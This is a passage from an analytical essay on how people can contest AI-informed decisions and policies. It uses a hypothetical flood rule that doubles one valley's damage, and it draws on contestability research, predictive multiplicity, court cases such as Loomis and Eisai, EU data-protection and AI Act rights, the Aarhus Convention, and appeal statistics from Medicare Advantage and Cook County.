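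Residents cannot leave out evidence of reliability, because the authority's argument fails if the eleven-million-euro gain elsewhere is an accident of the historical record. Few of them could assess that evidence, so someone else has to do it for them. In *Critical Elitism* (2017), Alfred Moore argues that expert authority can rest on open contestation by others who are able to judge it. A resident who cannot read a flood model may still be able to find out whether rival hydrologists have examined it and whether they found anything wrong.

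The problem of silence also arises among experts. If only the authority's contractor can run the system, the absence of criticism from hydrologists means very little. Their silence means more when they have access to the system, the time and money to study it, and no reason to fear losing future contracts. Lafont's distinction also applies to the choice of expert. Residents who pick a hydrologist because she takes the valley's losses seriously are deferring without technical knowledge, but they have reason to expect her to ask the questions they would ask, which they would not have if the authority picked her.

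Expert scrutiny can also fail to reach the public. Pamuk describes a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that estimates the risk of maltreatment when someone reports a concern about a child. The county published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. The tool's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions, and thought staff had reduced their effect by distrusting the scores. Pamuk objects that this argument stayed among academics, and that county officials never defended the choices behind the tool in a public forum that could reach the families most affected. In the valley, a hydrologist's report should therefore go to a body that has to answer it, and the residents need a summary they can use.

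A challenger also needs to know how the decision affects them. The objection from silence showed that residents lack this knowledge, since experience will not reveal a doubled flood risk for many years. The authority can provide it by publishing the valley's expected damage under the old and new rules, once someone independent has confirmed the figures. Residents would then have grounds to object from the day of publication. Their silence would be some evidence of consent, though still weak if they never saw the figures or lacked the means to object.

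### When no expert understands the mechanism either

Delegates cannot explain the mechanism to the residents if nobody understands it, as often happens with machine learning. People accept this kind of ignorance in medicine, where many would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that the ignorance is tolerable in medicine because researchers can test a treatment in controlled trials, patients have grounds for trusting their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same outcome. He thinks these conditions are often absent when governments use AI to exercise power.

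Nobody can run a randomised trial on one river basin, but simulations of past floods provide a partial test of an opaque flood-management rule. The downstream towns share the authority's aim of reducing total damage, while the valley's interests conflict with it. The towns might therefore reasonably accept a rule that the valley has good reason to resist, although both have seen the same evidence.

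Experts who do not understand a system can still study how it behaves. Lazar lists questions that an adequate explanation should answer. Would a small change in the data have led to a very different result? Did the engineers choose arbitrarily among models that performed about equally well but would have harmed different people? An analyst can answer both by running the system and the alternative models many times. If five equally good models would each have led the authority to flood a different valley, it cannot say that the evidence required it to flood this one, and it owes the residents a reason for its choice.

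Such tests cannot replace everything that understanding would provide. An engineer who knows why a rule works may be able to say whether it will hold in a flood larger than any on record. If nobody knows why it works, the evidence covers only the conditions tested, and the authority should claim no more than that. Residents who can show that future floods will differ from past ones then have a serious objection, even if they cannot say how the rule would fail. Any claim that no better rule exists has a similar weakness. If the system searches for a rule that spares the valley and finds none, the terrain may make one impossible, or the search may have been poor. A second search by a different method would reduce this doubt but not remove it.

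Lazar thinks communities that rely on opaque processes also lose some self-determination. He compares a person who lives by a horoscope and happens to prosper with someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right, and he regards the horoscope reader as less self-determining. A horoscope has no tested record, so the comparison is unfair when a rule has one. But people governed by such a rule still lose some self-determination, and a successful appeal would not restore it. A community may decide that ten million euros a year is worth that loss. To decide this for themselves, people need reasons they can follow for using the system, and they need to be told plainly that nobody can explain how it works.

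### What citizens still have to comprehend

People can challenge an AI-informed policy without understanding how the analysis works, but only if they know the policy's aims, trade-offs and effect on them, and someone accountable to them can test whether the analysis is reliable. Contestability therefore replaces understanding of the mechanism for most complaints, but these delegates must still understand the evidence of reliability, and citizens must still understand the policy's aims and effects. A government that withholds the aims and effects cannot make up for it with a generous right of appeal.

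The authority's duty to explain its policy in public therefore comes first among the tests for a set of channels, because people without that information may never discover that they have anything to challenge. The explanation should state the policy's effect on each community, since a figure for the whole basin would hide the valley's loss.

Comprehension is also necessary at the hearing. If a tribunal rejected the valley's case because another opaque system had found no fault with the flood rule, the residents would again have a decision against them and no reasons they could dispute. The tribunal's members must understand their own grounds for upholding the rule and state them in terms the residents can answer, though they need not understand how the rule came about.

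## Grounds for a challenge that do not require understanding the system

A resident who knows what the flood rule is for and what it does to her street still needs evidence to challenge it before a tribunal, and the reason for a decision may not provide any. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a loan applicant whom an algorithm rejected because of her short credit history and high debts. She understands the explanation, but nothing in it helps her show that the refusal was a mistake.

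Freiesleben, Meding and König try to define such evidence precisely in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They write about decisions on individuals, such as loans and accusations of cheating, so their account needs additions before it can apply to a policy.

### Contesting a decision or adapting to it

Research on explainable AI has mostly dealt with recourse, which means telling people what to change about themselves to get a better result. A bank might advise a rejected applicant to pay off her other loans first. In giving this advice, the bank assumes that it judged her correctly. If she follows the advice, the bank changes its decision because she has become someone who would repay. An applicant who contests the refusal claims that she would have repaid all along, and she wants the bank to correct its decision.

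The water authority would be offering recourse if it sent valley residents leaflets about flood doors and raised electrical sockets. Residents might well welcome the leaflets, but fitting a flood door does not challenge the rule, and an authority that offers only leaflets is treating the rule as settled.

### Correct by the decision maker's own standard

Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "normatively correct" if it meets the decision maker's own standard, whether or not that standard is morally good. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so its decision is correct in this sense if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not.

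When the bank lends, nobody knows who will repay, so it has to work from features such as salary and existing debt and choose how much risk to accept. If p(x) is the true probability that someone with features x repays, and τ is the bank's threshold, the "epistemically correct" decision is to lend when p(x) is greater than τ. The actual decision depends on the bank's estimate of p(x) and its record of the person's features, and both can be wrong.

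Suppose the bank lends to anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying. People with a certain salary and level of debt repay 85% of the time, but the bank's model estimates their chance at 70%, so the bank refuses them. The refusal is epistemically incorrect for all of them, and normatively incorrect for the 85 in every hundred who would have repaid. If the bank fixed its model and lent to the whole hundred, every loan would be epistemically correct under the bank's standard, but 15 would still be bad loans.

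The researchers use these definitions to separate four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for overturning a decision at the top:

| Level | What the challenger can show | Evidence that can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank misjudged her, because she would have repaid | Relevant facts that the bank left out |
| Epistemic contestability | Her features do not warrant the decision | Wrong records, or equally good models that disagree about her |
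| Somewhere contestability | The bank would decide wrongly about someone very similar | Some explanations of the model that clash with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone very similar | Weaker clashes of the same kind |

Only the top two levels give the bank a reason to reverse its decision. Nearly every model makes some mistakes, so proof that the model got a similar case wrong does not show that it got this applicant's case wrong.

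### Why standard explanations find errors only nearby

Standard explanation methods change a model's inputs slightly and record how the output changes. People can compare this with what they would expect. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the decision. In a public dataset of 1,000 German credit records, the researchers found an applicant who was rejected after asking for 1,344 but would have been accepted by the model after asking for 1,382. That looks absurd, because the two applications are almost identical and asking for more money should not help.

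LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one case, showed the same oddity and gave loan size a positive weight. A third method, Anchors, looks for a set of conditions that almost guarantees a particular result for similar cases. It might show an applicant that the model rejects long loans for people with a certain type of account, although she would expect their savings to qualify them.

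Such clashes show that something is wrong, but the paper proves that they do not show whose case was decided wrongly. In a simplified version of one of its counterexamples, a bank wants to lend to people with more than a 50% chance of repaying. It refuses an applicant whose true chance is 20% and accepts a very similar one whose true chance is 26%. The rejected applicant can point out a real error, because the bank treated two similar people differently. But the error is the other applicant's approval, and her own refusal should stand.

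This assumes that her intuition is sound, which it may not be. A bank, for example, has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, however similar they are otherwise.

The German credit example gives little evidence of how often real models behave so strangely. The model that preferred the larger loan was a decision tree that the researchers deliberately let grow without limit. It classified 68% of its test cases correctly, and a bank that accepted everybody would have done slightly better, since 70% of the people in the dataset were good risks. The proofs do not depend on this example.

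An error in a nearby case matters more when people are challenging a policy than when they are challenging a single decision. A borrower gains nothing from an error in her neighbour's case. But suppose a hydrologist finds that the flood rule opens the valley's gates at a forecast of 80 millimetres of rain, closes them at 81 and opens them again at 82. The residents are challenging the whole rule, which covers every forecast, so an error at 81 millimetres is an error in what they are challenging. It would justify correcting the rule at that point, but would justify dropping the rule only if such errors were common or costly enough to cancel the savings.

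### Evidence that can reverse a decision about one person

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can do more than this. The simplest is an incorrect feature value, such as an out-of-date job in the bank's records or a court judgment against somebody else with the same name. To use this ground, people need to see their records and try corrected values in the model, which the researchers call what-if access. If the corrected values produce a different result, the bank can hardly object, because it would have to question the model it relies on. But this kind of challenge cannot expose a bad model, because it assumes the model is right.

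Neglected overruling evidence consists of facts that the model did not use. A student accused of cheating on an essay may have handwritten notes and early drafts that show how she wrote it. The accusation may have been reasonable given what the software measured, but not once somebody looks at the drafts. The paper proves that, if the models are ideal, using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice the school has no model that includes handwritten notes, so the student has to argue that hers should change the result, and she and the school end up negotiating.

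Predictive multiplicity exists when equally well-supported models give conflicting outputs for the same case. People who build a model make many choices that the data do not settle, including the random numbers used to start training. Other choices produce models that perform about as well overall but may treat a particular loan applicant differently. If half of these models would have accepted her, the bank cannot claim that the evidence required a refusal.

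The researchers turn this into a lower bound on error. Either the models that refuse the applicant are wrong or the models that accept her are, depending on whether she deserves the loan. So the chance that a randomly chosen model gets her case wrong is at least the share of models in the smaller group. The bank can avoid this conclusion if it has good reason to think its own model is better than the others.

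### Five flood models that disagree

Suppose the basin has five flood models that are equally accurate on past floods. The new rule leads to less total damage than the old one in three of them and more in the other two. Assume that the models are random draws from the same modelling process and that the measurements behind them are correct. The smaller share is two out of five, so an authority that picked one of these models at random and chose the rule with less damage in that model would have had an estimated chance of at least about 40% of choosing the wrong rule.

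The 40% figure describes how unreliable this way of choosing a rule is, not the chance that the new rule is wrong. The probability that the authority chose wrongly also depends on what else people know about the river. If separate measurements left no doubt that the new rule reduces damage, the authority would have reached the right answer by a poor method.

Five models are also a very small sample. On a 95% confidence interval, the new rule could do better in anywhere from about 15% to 95% of all the models the process might produce. If 500 models split 300 to 200, the range would narrow to 56–64%. Small samples also tend to understate disagreement, as the paper notes. If all possible models split evenly, the smaller side would average only 31% in samples of five.

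Counting models ignores how much money is at stake in each. Both columns below show a split of three to two:

| Model | Yearly saving from the new rule, case A (million euros) | Yearly saving from the new rule, case B (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| The authority's own | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 9 | 2 |
| Third | 8 | 1 |
| Fourth | −1 | −8 |
| Fifth | −1 | −15 |
| Average | 5 | −2 |

If all five models deserve equal weight, the new rule is a good bet in case A and a bad one in case B, even though it does better in most models in both cases. Residents should therefore ask for the size of the difference in each model, as well as the number of models in which the rule does better.

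A three-to-two split shows that the flood record does not settle the choice between the rules. The authority can no longer answer the valley's residents by citing its model's performance on past floods, because two equally accurate models give the opposite result. It has to explain why its own model deserves more trust, or why it is right to take the risk.

The disagreement among the five models does not prove that the old flood rule is better. If a tribunal restored the old rule on this evidence alone, the downstream towns could use the same models to challenge that decision. Freiesleben and colleagues treat predictive multiplicity as a ground for reversing a decision. This is easier to accept for a loan, where the bank that chose the model bears most of the cost of reversal, whereas reversing the new flood rule would shift flood damage onto other people. The disagreement is a good reason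 to make the authority reconsider the rule, but the tribunal would need further grounds before overturning it.

Suppose the same five models disagree about total damage but all show the valley's damage doubling. The harm to the valley is then well supported, but the benefit that is supposed to justify it is in doubt.

Agreement among the five models would not prove the rule right, because they were all trained on the same floods and could share the same mistake. It also matters who selects the models. The researchers want the comparison models to be a random sample, chosen without regard to the person's own features. A hydrologist who trained a thousand models and presented only the two that suited the valley would show very little, as would an authority that did the same to defend its rule.

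### Testing a decision against its justification

All of this evidence concerns whether a decision maker has correctly applied its own principles. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside objections to the principles themselves. They also assume that the two sides want compatible things, as when a bank wants to identify reliable borrowers and a reliable borrower wants to be recognized as one. They acknowledge that many disputes are different, and the valley dispute is among those.

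Henin and Le Métayer (2021), in *A framework to contest and justify algorithmic decisions*, base both justifications and challenges on the norm that a decision is supposed to meet. An explanation helps people understand a decision, whereas a justification is meant to convince them that it is a good one. A justification therefore needs evidence that the decision meets a norm independent of the algorithm, and a challenger can use the same norm to argue that it does not. Henin and Le Métayer also built Algocate, a tool that generates evidence for and against a decision.

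Freiesleben and colleagues think the idea is sound but the tool is hard to use, because someone must first write out all the norms in logical form and rank the strength of every argument. That would not work for a legal duty to reduce flood damage "with due regard to every community", because defining "due regard" precisely would require settling the dispute first. But a tribunal does not need the software, since judges routinely apply vague standards to particular facts. They can ask the authority what regard it gave the valley and what evidence it has of that.

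Other work supports the distinction between explaining and justifying. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts about AI regulation and distinguished descriptive explainability (how a system works) from normative explainability (why its use and results are acceptable). A description can be complete and accurate without giving anyone a reason to accept the decision. The interviews show how specialists think about the problem, but they don't establish which arguments win cases. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, go further and argue that understanding why a decision is correct serves contestability better than transparency about the algorithm does.

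Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, suggest what people could receive in practice, using examples such as a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. They drafted a sheet listing the agency's own principles for the system, and proposed another reporting whether the system meets them in use. A challenger needs the second sheet. If an organisation claims that its algorithm is race-neutral and the results look racially biased, people can hold it to that claim and ask for a review.

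An authority could defeat this approach by writing its principles after seeing the results, because almost any flood rule is the best rule for some aim. The comparison works only if the authority records its aims before the search begins, or if the standard comes from elsewhere, such as the law that created the authority. Kolářová and Schmude also insist that public institutions, rather than the people they decide about, must carry the main responsibility for checking whether decisions are legitimate.

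### Grounds for challenging a policy

Freiesleben and colleagues do not apply their three kinds of evidence to general policies. The five grounds below are this reference's own extension of their work and of the norm-based approach:

- Aims and weights: the authority pursued the wrong goal, or gave some losses too little weight.
- Data: the facts that went into the analysis are wrong or incomplete.
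- Forecasts: the analysis gives a poor or uncertain picture of what the policy will do.
- Omitted options: the authority overlooked a policy that would have served its aims, or fairer aims, better.
- Distribution of harm: the policy places more on some people than the authority can justify, even if the analysis contains no error.

An objection to the data is the most like a challenge to a single decision, because residents know best which houses are missing from the authority's register. An objection to the forecasts can cite predictive multiplicity, as with the five flood models, or evidence that future rainfall will differ from past rainfall. Residents can also object that the water authority omitted options, since it has many possible rules to choose from. This objection has no real counterpart in the loan example, where the bank can only approve or refuse.

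How far an objection gets depends on which other rule the tribunal has in mind. Yearly damage is 50 million euros under the old rule, 40 million under the new one and 41 million under the overlooked rule that would spare the valley. Taken one at a time, three of the objections would have to establish the following:

| Ground | To make the old rule better | To make the overlooked rule better |
|---|---|---|
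| Weights | A euro of damage in the valley should count for more than 11 euros elsewhere | It should count for more than 2 euros elsewhere |
| Data | The new rule adds over 11 million euros to the valley's yearly damage, where the authority estimated 1 million | It adds over 2 million |
| Forecasts | The new rule saves other places less than 1 million euros a year, where the authority estimated 11 million | It saves them less than 1 million more than the overlooked rule does, where the authority's figures imply 2 million |

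Suppose the residents prove that the register omits so many houses that the rule really adds 2.5 million euros a year to the valley's damage. This doesn't help them if the new rule is compared only with the old one, because it still saves 8.5 million euros overall. They win if it is also compared with the overlooked rule, which turns out to be better by half a million euros. An authority that compares its policy only with the previous one therefore makes that policy much harder to challenge, perhaps without meaning to. It should have to show which other options it examined.

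An objection to how the harm is distributed does not depend on these totals. If a law limited the extra damage that any one community must bear to 500,000 euros a year, the authority's own estimate of 1 million would be enough to show a breach. Without such a limit, the residents must argue that an extra 250 euros per person per year is more than the authority can fairly ask of them. This is the argument that reasonable tribunals are most likely to disagree about.

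### Checking the inputs or running the model

*State v. Loomis* (2016) shows how much a challenge can depend on the information available to the challenger. Eric Loomis asked the Supreme Court of Wisconsin to overturn his sentence because the judge had considered his COMPAS score, which estimated his risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that because the formula was secret, he could not test whether the score was right, and that this denied him his right to a sentence based on accurate information.

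The court rejected Loomis's argument. The score came from his own answers and from public records of his criminal history, and he had been able to check both. But the court ruled that a score could not determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. It also required reports to judges to include warnings, among them that the formula was secret and that some studies had raised questions about how the tool classified minority offenders. The sentencing judge had also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

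In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, Loomis could look for incorrect feature values but had no what-if access. The score could still have been wrong if all his answers were right but the formula gave them the wrong weights. If he had found a mistake, he could not have worked out whether it affected the score.

*R (Eisai) v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2008) concerned a general policy. The institute (NICE) advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments are worth their cost. It had recommended against using a group of drugs for people with mild Alzheimer's disease, based partly on an economic model. During the consultation, NICE gave Eisai, which marketed one of the drugs, a read-only copy of the model, so Eisai could look at the spreadsheet but could not change the assumptions to see how the result would change.

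The Court of Appeal decided that fairness required NICE to release a version of the model that Eisai could run. The court recognised that NICE had already disclosed a great deal, but Eisai could not properly test the model's reliability without changing its inputs. The judges held that Eisai should have had a proper chance to argue that NICE was wrong about the drugs, but they did not decide whether it was.

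The rulings are compatible, because they come from different countries and Loomis was appealing against a sentence, whereas Eisai was taking part in a public consultation and had the staff to examine an economic model. But they show two very different rights that the valley's residents could have. The right Loomis had would let them check whether the authority had recorded their houses correctly. If they had the right Eisai won, their hydrologist could test whether the rule still came out ahead after giving the valley's losses more weight and replacing the rainfall record.

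## Notice, legal rights and help for people who object

Eisai could use its right to run an economic model because it knew the model existed and could pay people to test it. Most people who object to an AI-informed decision lack at least one of these advantages.

Someone with a formal right to challenge a decision can use that right only if she meets five conditions. She must find out that an AI system played a part, see the record, have standing (the legal entitlement to bring a case), afford expert help, and be safe from retaliation, for example by an office that will decide on her next payment. If each condition rules out 37% of the people who met the earlier ones, only about 10% meet all five.

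### How few errors appeals correct

Suppose an agency makes 5,000 wrong decisions in a year. People appeal against 10% of them, and the forum reverses 80% of those. The agency could truthfully announce that four out of five appeals against wrong decisions succeed, but appeals would correct 400 of the wrong decisions, or 8%, and the other 4,600 would stand.

The share of errors that appeals correct is the share people appeal against multiplied by the share of those errors the forum reverses. A forum that never missed an error would correct 500 decisions. If twice as many people appealed to the existing forum, it would correct 800, provided the new cases were as strong as the old ones and the forum could cope with them. When so few people appeal, helping more people appeal corrects more errors than perfecting the hearing.

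Real figures from Medicare Advantage in the United States are close to this example. Under this programme, private insurers provide public health cover for older and disabled people, and nearly all members need the insurer's approval in advance for some treatments. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Only 11.5% of these refusals were appealed, but insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of those. Appeals therefore changed about 380,000 refusals, or 9.3% of the total.

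Unlike in the invented example, nobody knows how many of the 4.1 million refusals were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the refusals that weren't appealed might have been reversed much less often. But if only 20% of those remaining 3.6 million refusals would have been overturned on appeal, that would still be about 730,000, nearly twice as many as appeals changed. KFF points out that a first request may have lacked the necessary documents. In that case the insurer may have judged the original file correctly, and the appeal succeeded because it supplied the missing documents.

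Appeal rates and success rates vary greatly between insurers and programmes. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed against 1.6% of refusals and won 51% of the time, while Centene overturned 95.5% of the refusals its members appealed against. The government itself runs traditional Medicare, which requires advance approval for far fewer services. People in that programme appealed against 6.4% of refusals in 2022 and won 28.7% of first-level appeals.

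The latest federal findings on care after a hospital stay come from an inspector general's review of the 19 largest Medicare Advantage companies in June 2024, described in HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026). The companies refused 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals and reversed 36% of refusals on appeal. For rehabilitation facilities, they refused 54% of requests and reversed 43% of refusals on appeal. They refused 12% of requests for nursing facilities. Patients appealed against 18% of those refusals and won 95% of the appeals, according to *Federal Fraud Watchdog Documents How Medicare Advantage Fails People* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against these insurers. The inspectors could not tell from the data how many refusals were improper. Even patients who win usually wait in hospital for five or six days during an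 appeal.

These figures, including the 80.7% reversal rate, do not measure how well AI performs. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the share of refusals made with it is unknown. Insurers must report the number of requests, refusals and appeals and their outcomes, but KFF does not list AI use among the things they report. A regulator could begin to fill this gap by asking insurers to mark each refusal that involved an AI system.

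### Finding out that a system played a part

Public defenders, whom the state pays to represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, have a professional duty to look for weak evidence, but even they can miss the use of AI. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people in the US public defence community about software that helps convict people, including facial recognition and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. Several thought the police deliberately concealed their use of facial recognition. An officer would search for a face, a detective would show the resulting photograph to a witness alongside several others, and the defence would hear only that the witness had picked out the suspect.

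Laboratories gave some notice that they had used DNA software, but lawyers could not always recognise it. A report might give a likelihood ratio without naming the program that produced it, so a lawyer had to know that conventional tests express their results differently to realise that software had been used. One defender learned that the local laboratory was adopting such a program when an outside expert who had heard about it passed on the news.

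Even defenders who found out about facial recognition often could not challenge it. Prosecutors described it as an investigative lead and presented only the witness's identification at trial. Courts hold reliability hearings on evidence that a party wants to use at trial, so most refused to examine the facial recognition search that had put the suspect's photograph in front of the witness.

The Court of Justice of the European Union faced a similar problem in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied an automated score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to contest a decision only if it was solely automated, and SCHUFA argued that it had merely produced a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision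 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank would be unable to give one.

This partly answers Almada's question of whether the right covers decisions that a human formally makes. A welfare office cannot avoid Article 22 by having an official sign off a contractor's score if the official nearly always follows it. If the official seriously weighs the score against other evidence, the decision probably falls outside the article, even if the score changes the outcome.

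Article 22 also protects people less clearly against public authorities than against companies. It expressly guarantees human intervention and a right to contest when an automated decision is based on a contract or consent. Public authorities usually rely instead on a law that authorises the decision. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but the article does not list them.

### Seeing the record

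Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can ask whether she has been subject to an automated decision and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computational step would be enough.

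The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. That would give her something close to what-if access, which would help her challenge a mistaken record but not a bad model. The judgment does more against secrecy, because a company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

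An explanation still has to come from the organisation under challenge. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) contrasts explanation with disclosure, which lets outsiders see the documents or data for themselves. Someone who explains a decision chooses what to include, and often nobody outside can check the account. The paper criticises the draft of the EU's AI Act, but its point applies to any right that ends with an explanation. Such a right is also worth little if the official who owes the explanation cannot see the record. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the paper recalls, an algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. When victims challenged the system, officials said they could not access the algorithm's inputs.

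Sometimes the record does not exist. One of Jin and Salehi's interviewees said police were only required to keep a screenshot of the first eight of about 200 matches from a facial recognition search. Another asked a software company for its bug reports and learned it had none. Laboratories often ran DNA software only on the prosecution's account of who had contributed to a sample, so no result existed for the defence's account. Defenders could ask for another run, but some laboratories told prosecutors about these requests, which revealed the defence's strategy.

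The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds two rights for individuals. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when they use certain high-risk AI systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person who suffers a significant adverse decision obtain an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human takes a real part. It doesn't give the person a right to have the decision changed, so they need another route to appeal.

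Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the uses that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties, so it may technically already apply. But it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so people probably cannot rely on it until December 2027.

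Colorado has also moved towards rights for individuals. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, a study of algorithmic property valuation, notes that the state replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026. The new law takes effect in January 2027 and centres on notice, explanations of adverse outcomes and human review. It drops the requirement that organisations assess a system's impact when they introduce it and every year afterwards. People will be able to question their own results but will lose a regular source of information about how the system treats everyone.

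### Rights against a general policy

These individual rights are of little use to the valley's residents. The flood rule does not process their personal data, so they have nothing to request under the GDPR. Article 86 excludes AI systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure, including the water supply, so the residents would have no right to an explanation under it even if the authority's system counted as high-risk on that basis.

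They would have to rely on older law. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public authority acted lawfully, followed a fair procedure and reached a rational decision, but not usually whether a better policy was available. In England and Wales, a claimant needs a "sufficient interest", which people who face higher flood damage should be able to show. She must also file the claim promptly, and no later than three months after the grounds first arise. Residents may not be able to tell from experience alone that their flood risk has doubled until a decade has passed, so anyone who waits for that evidence will file long after the deadline.

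Standing can be harder to establish elsewhere. People who want to annul an EU measure directly often have to show that it affects them because of attributes peculiar to them, a test the Court of Justice set in *Plaumann* (1963). Under that test, a claimant's case is weaker if thousands of other people suffer in the same way. Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022) describes the broader problem that courts generally deal with a decision's impact on particular people. A policy may do great harm in total while harming each person too little, or too differently, for anyone to have a strong case.

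People can submit public comments without having to show legal standing. The US Administrative Procedure Act generally requires federal agencies to publish proposed rules, accept comments from anyone and explain the final rule, and courts expect agencies to answer significant objections. Commenting takes little effort, and people can do it while the agency can still change the rule. But the agency judges its own proposal, and a commenter who wants someone else to judge it has to go to court.

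The strongest protection for the valley comes from the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental decisions with more than forty parties, most of them in Europe. It lets people request environmental information without giving a reason, including the cost-benefit analyses and assumptions behind environmental decisions. Authorities must let the public take part while they are preparing an environmental plan. The treaty also requires access to courts at a cost that is not prohibitive, and in many cases makes it easier for environmental groups to gain standing.

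The treaty still leaves gaps. An authority may refuse to disclose information that is commercially confidential or protected by intellectual property rights, although it must interpret these exceptions narrowly and consider the public interest. The treaty gives access to information the authority holds, and it is unclear whether a resident could insist on running the flood model. The table compares the rights people typically have in Europe:

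| | Decision about one person | General policy |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She can learn of solely automated decisions, and later of some high-risk systems that assist a human | The authority publishes a proposal if the law requires consultation |
| Record | An explanation of how a system used her data | Documents the authority holds, with the strongest rights in environmental cases |
| Standing | She has it because the decision is about her | She must show a sufficient or sometimes a distinctive interest |
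| Likely result of winning | A new decision in her case | A ruling that the policy is unlawful, often followed by a fresh decision from the same authority |

The Aarhus Convention helps the residents because their dispute is about a river. It would not help them if an AI system had instead designed a school funding formula that cost each of them 250 euros a year. They would then have judicial review and whatever consultation the national law on schools required.

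### Paying for expertise

Suppose a technical challenge to the flood rule costs 300,000 euros for lawyers and a hydrologist who can test the model. Each resident loses 250 euros a year under the rule. A resident who paid for the case herself would need 1,200 years to recover the money, even if she was certain to win, so nobody brings the case alone.

The case would be a good investment for the valley as a whole. The residents together lose a million euros a year, so if victory were certain, the case would repay its cost in less than four months. Divided among 4,000 people, the cost is 75 euros each. Even with a 20% chance of winning, a resident could expect to save 1,000 euros over twenty years, ignoring interest, so paying her share would be worthwhile if at least 300 people split the bill. But those who pay nothing would benefit just as much, and so many people may wait for their neighbours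 to pay that the case never starts. Pettit, following Olson, worried that a small group with a lot to lose would organise too easily, but the price of expertise could prevent that.

Rules that limit legal costs remove only part of the expense of objecting. In England and Wales, an individual who loses an environmental case under the Aarhus Convention normally pays no more than £5,000 towards the other side's costs, but she still has to pay for her own experts, such as a hydrologist.

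Money may not be enough to secure an expert. The defenders Jin and Salehi interviewed found that many people who understood the software worked for the companies that sold it or for government laboratories. In one jurisdiction, the court didn't pay experts until the case was over. One software company used to make experts sign agreements that, as one interviewee read them, could bar an expert who found a fault from telling the court about it without the company's consent.

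Defenders needed experts partly to overcome judges' and jurors' trust in machines. Some said that judges treated DNA software as if it were as reliable as conventional DNA testing, and that jurors took a very large likelihood ratio to mean certainty. Offices with their own specialists could get quick advice on which records to request and which arguments might work, but most offices could not afford such staff. These accounts come from 17 people on one side of criminal cases, so they do not establish how often each problem occurs, and judges or prosecutors might describe the same cases differently.

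### Being safe from retaliation

A welfare claimant who accuses an office of an error may fear that it will look more closely at her next claim. A hydrologist may fear losing work from the water authority. One defender worried that laboratory analysts would not criticise software in court because they depended on the government for their jobs. Such fear is hard to measure because people who are too afraid to complain leave no complaints to count.

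The Aarhus Convention requires governments to ensure that people who exercise their rights under it are not penalised, persecuted or harassed. A forum can also make clear that an appeal will not lead to a worse decision. Property owners who appeal to the Board of Review in Cook County, Illinois, have little reason to fear one, since, according to Liu, the board's value exceeded the assessor's for only 0.01% of properties.

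### Who appeals when everyone has the right

Cook County also provides evidence on what happens when everyone has the same formal right. The county, which includes Chicago, taxes homes in proportion to an official valuation. Since 2021 it has introduced a machine-learning model for these valuations, one region at a time. An owner can appeal to the county assessor and then to the Board of Review, which charges no fee.

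The Cook County Treasurer's *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (2025) examined more than two million appeals by homeowners and businesses from 2021 to 2023. Homeowners contested nearly 46% of valuations in the highest-income areas and 11% in the lowest-income areas. Part of this gap may be harmless, because the new model lowered valuations in several poorer parts of Chicago and gave owners there less reason to appeal. But poorer owners may also have less time, less internet access and less confidence that they can win. Lawyers usually take a share of the tax they save their clients, so they look for clients with expensive homes.

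Race matters as well as income. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-Leon and Howard, 2021) found that, even within small neighbourhoods, minority owners' valuations were 5–6% higher relative to market price than their neighbours'. According to the Cook County Treasurer's summary, the paper also found that Black and Hispanic owners in the county were less likely to appeal and less likely to win if they did, and that they received smaller reductions when they won. These findings describe the valuations the county used before it adopted the model.

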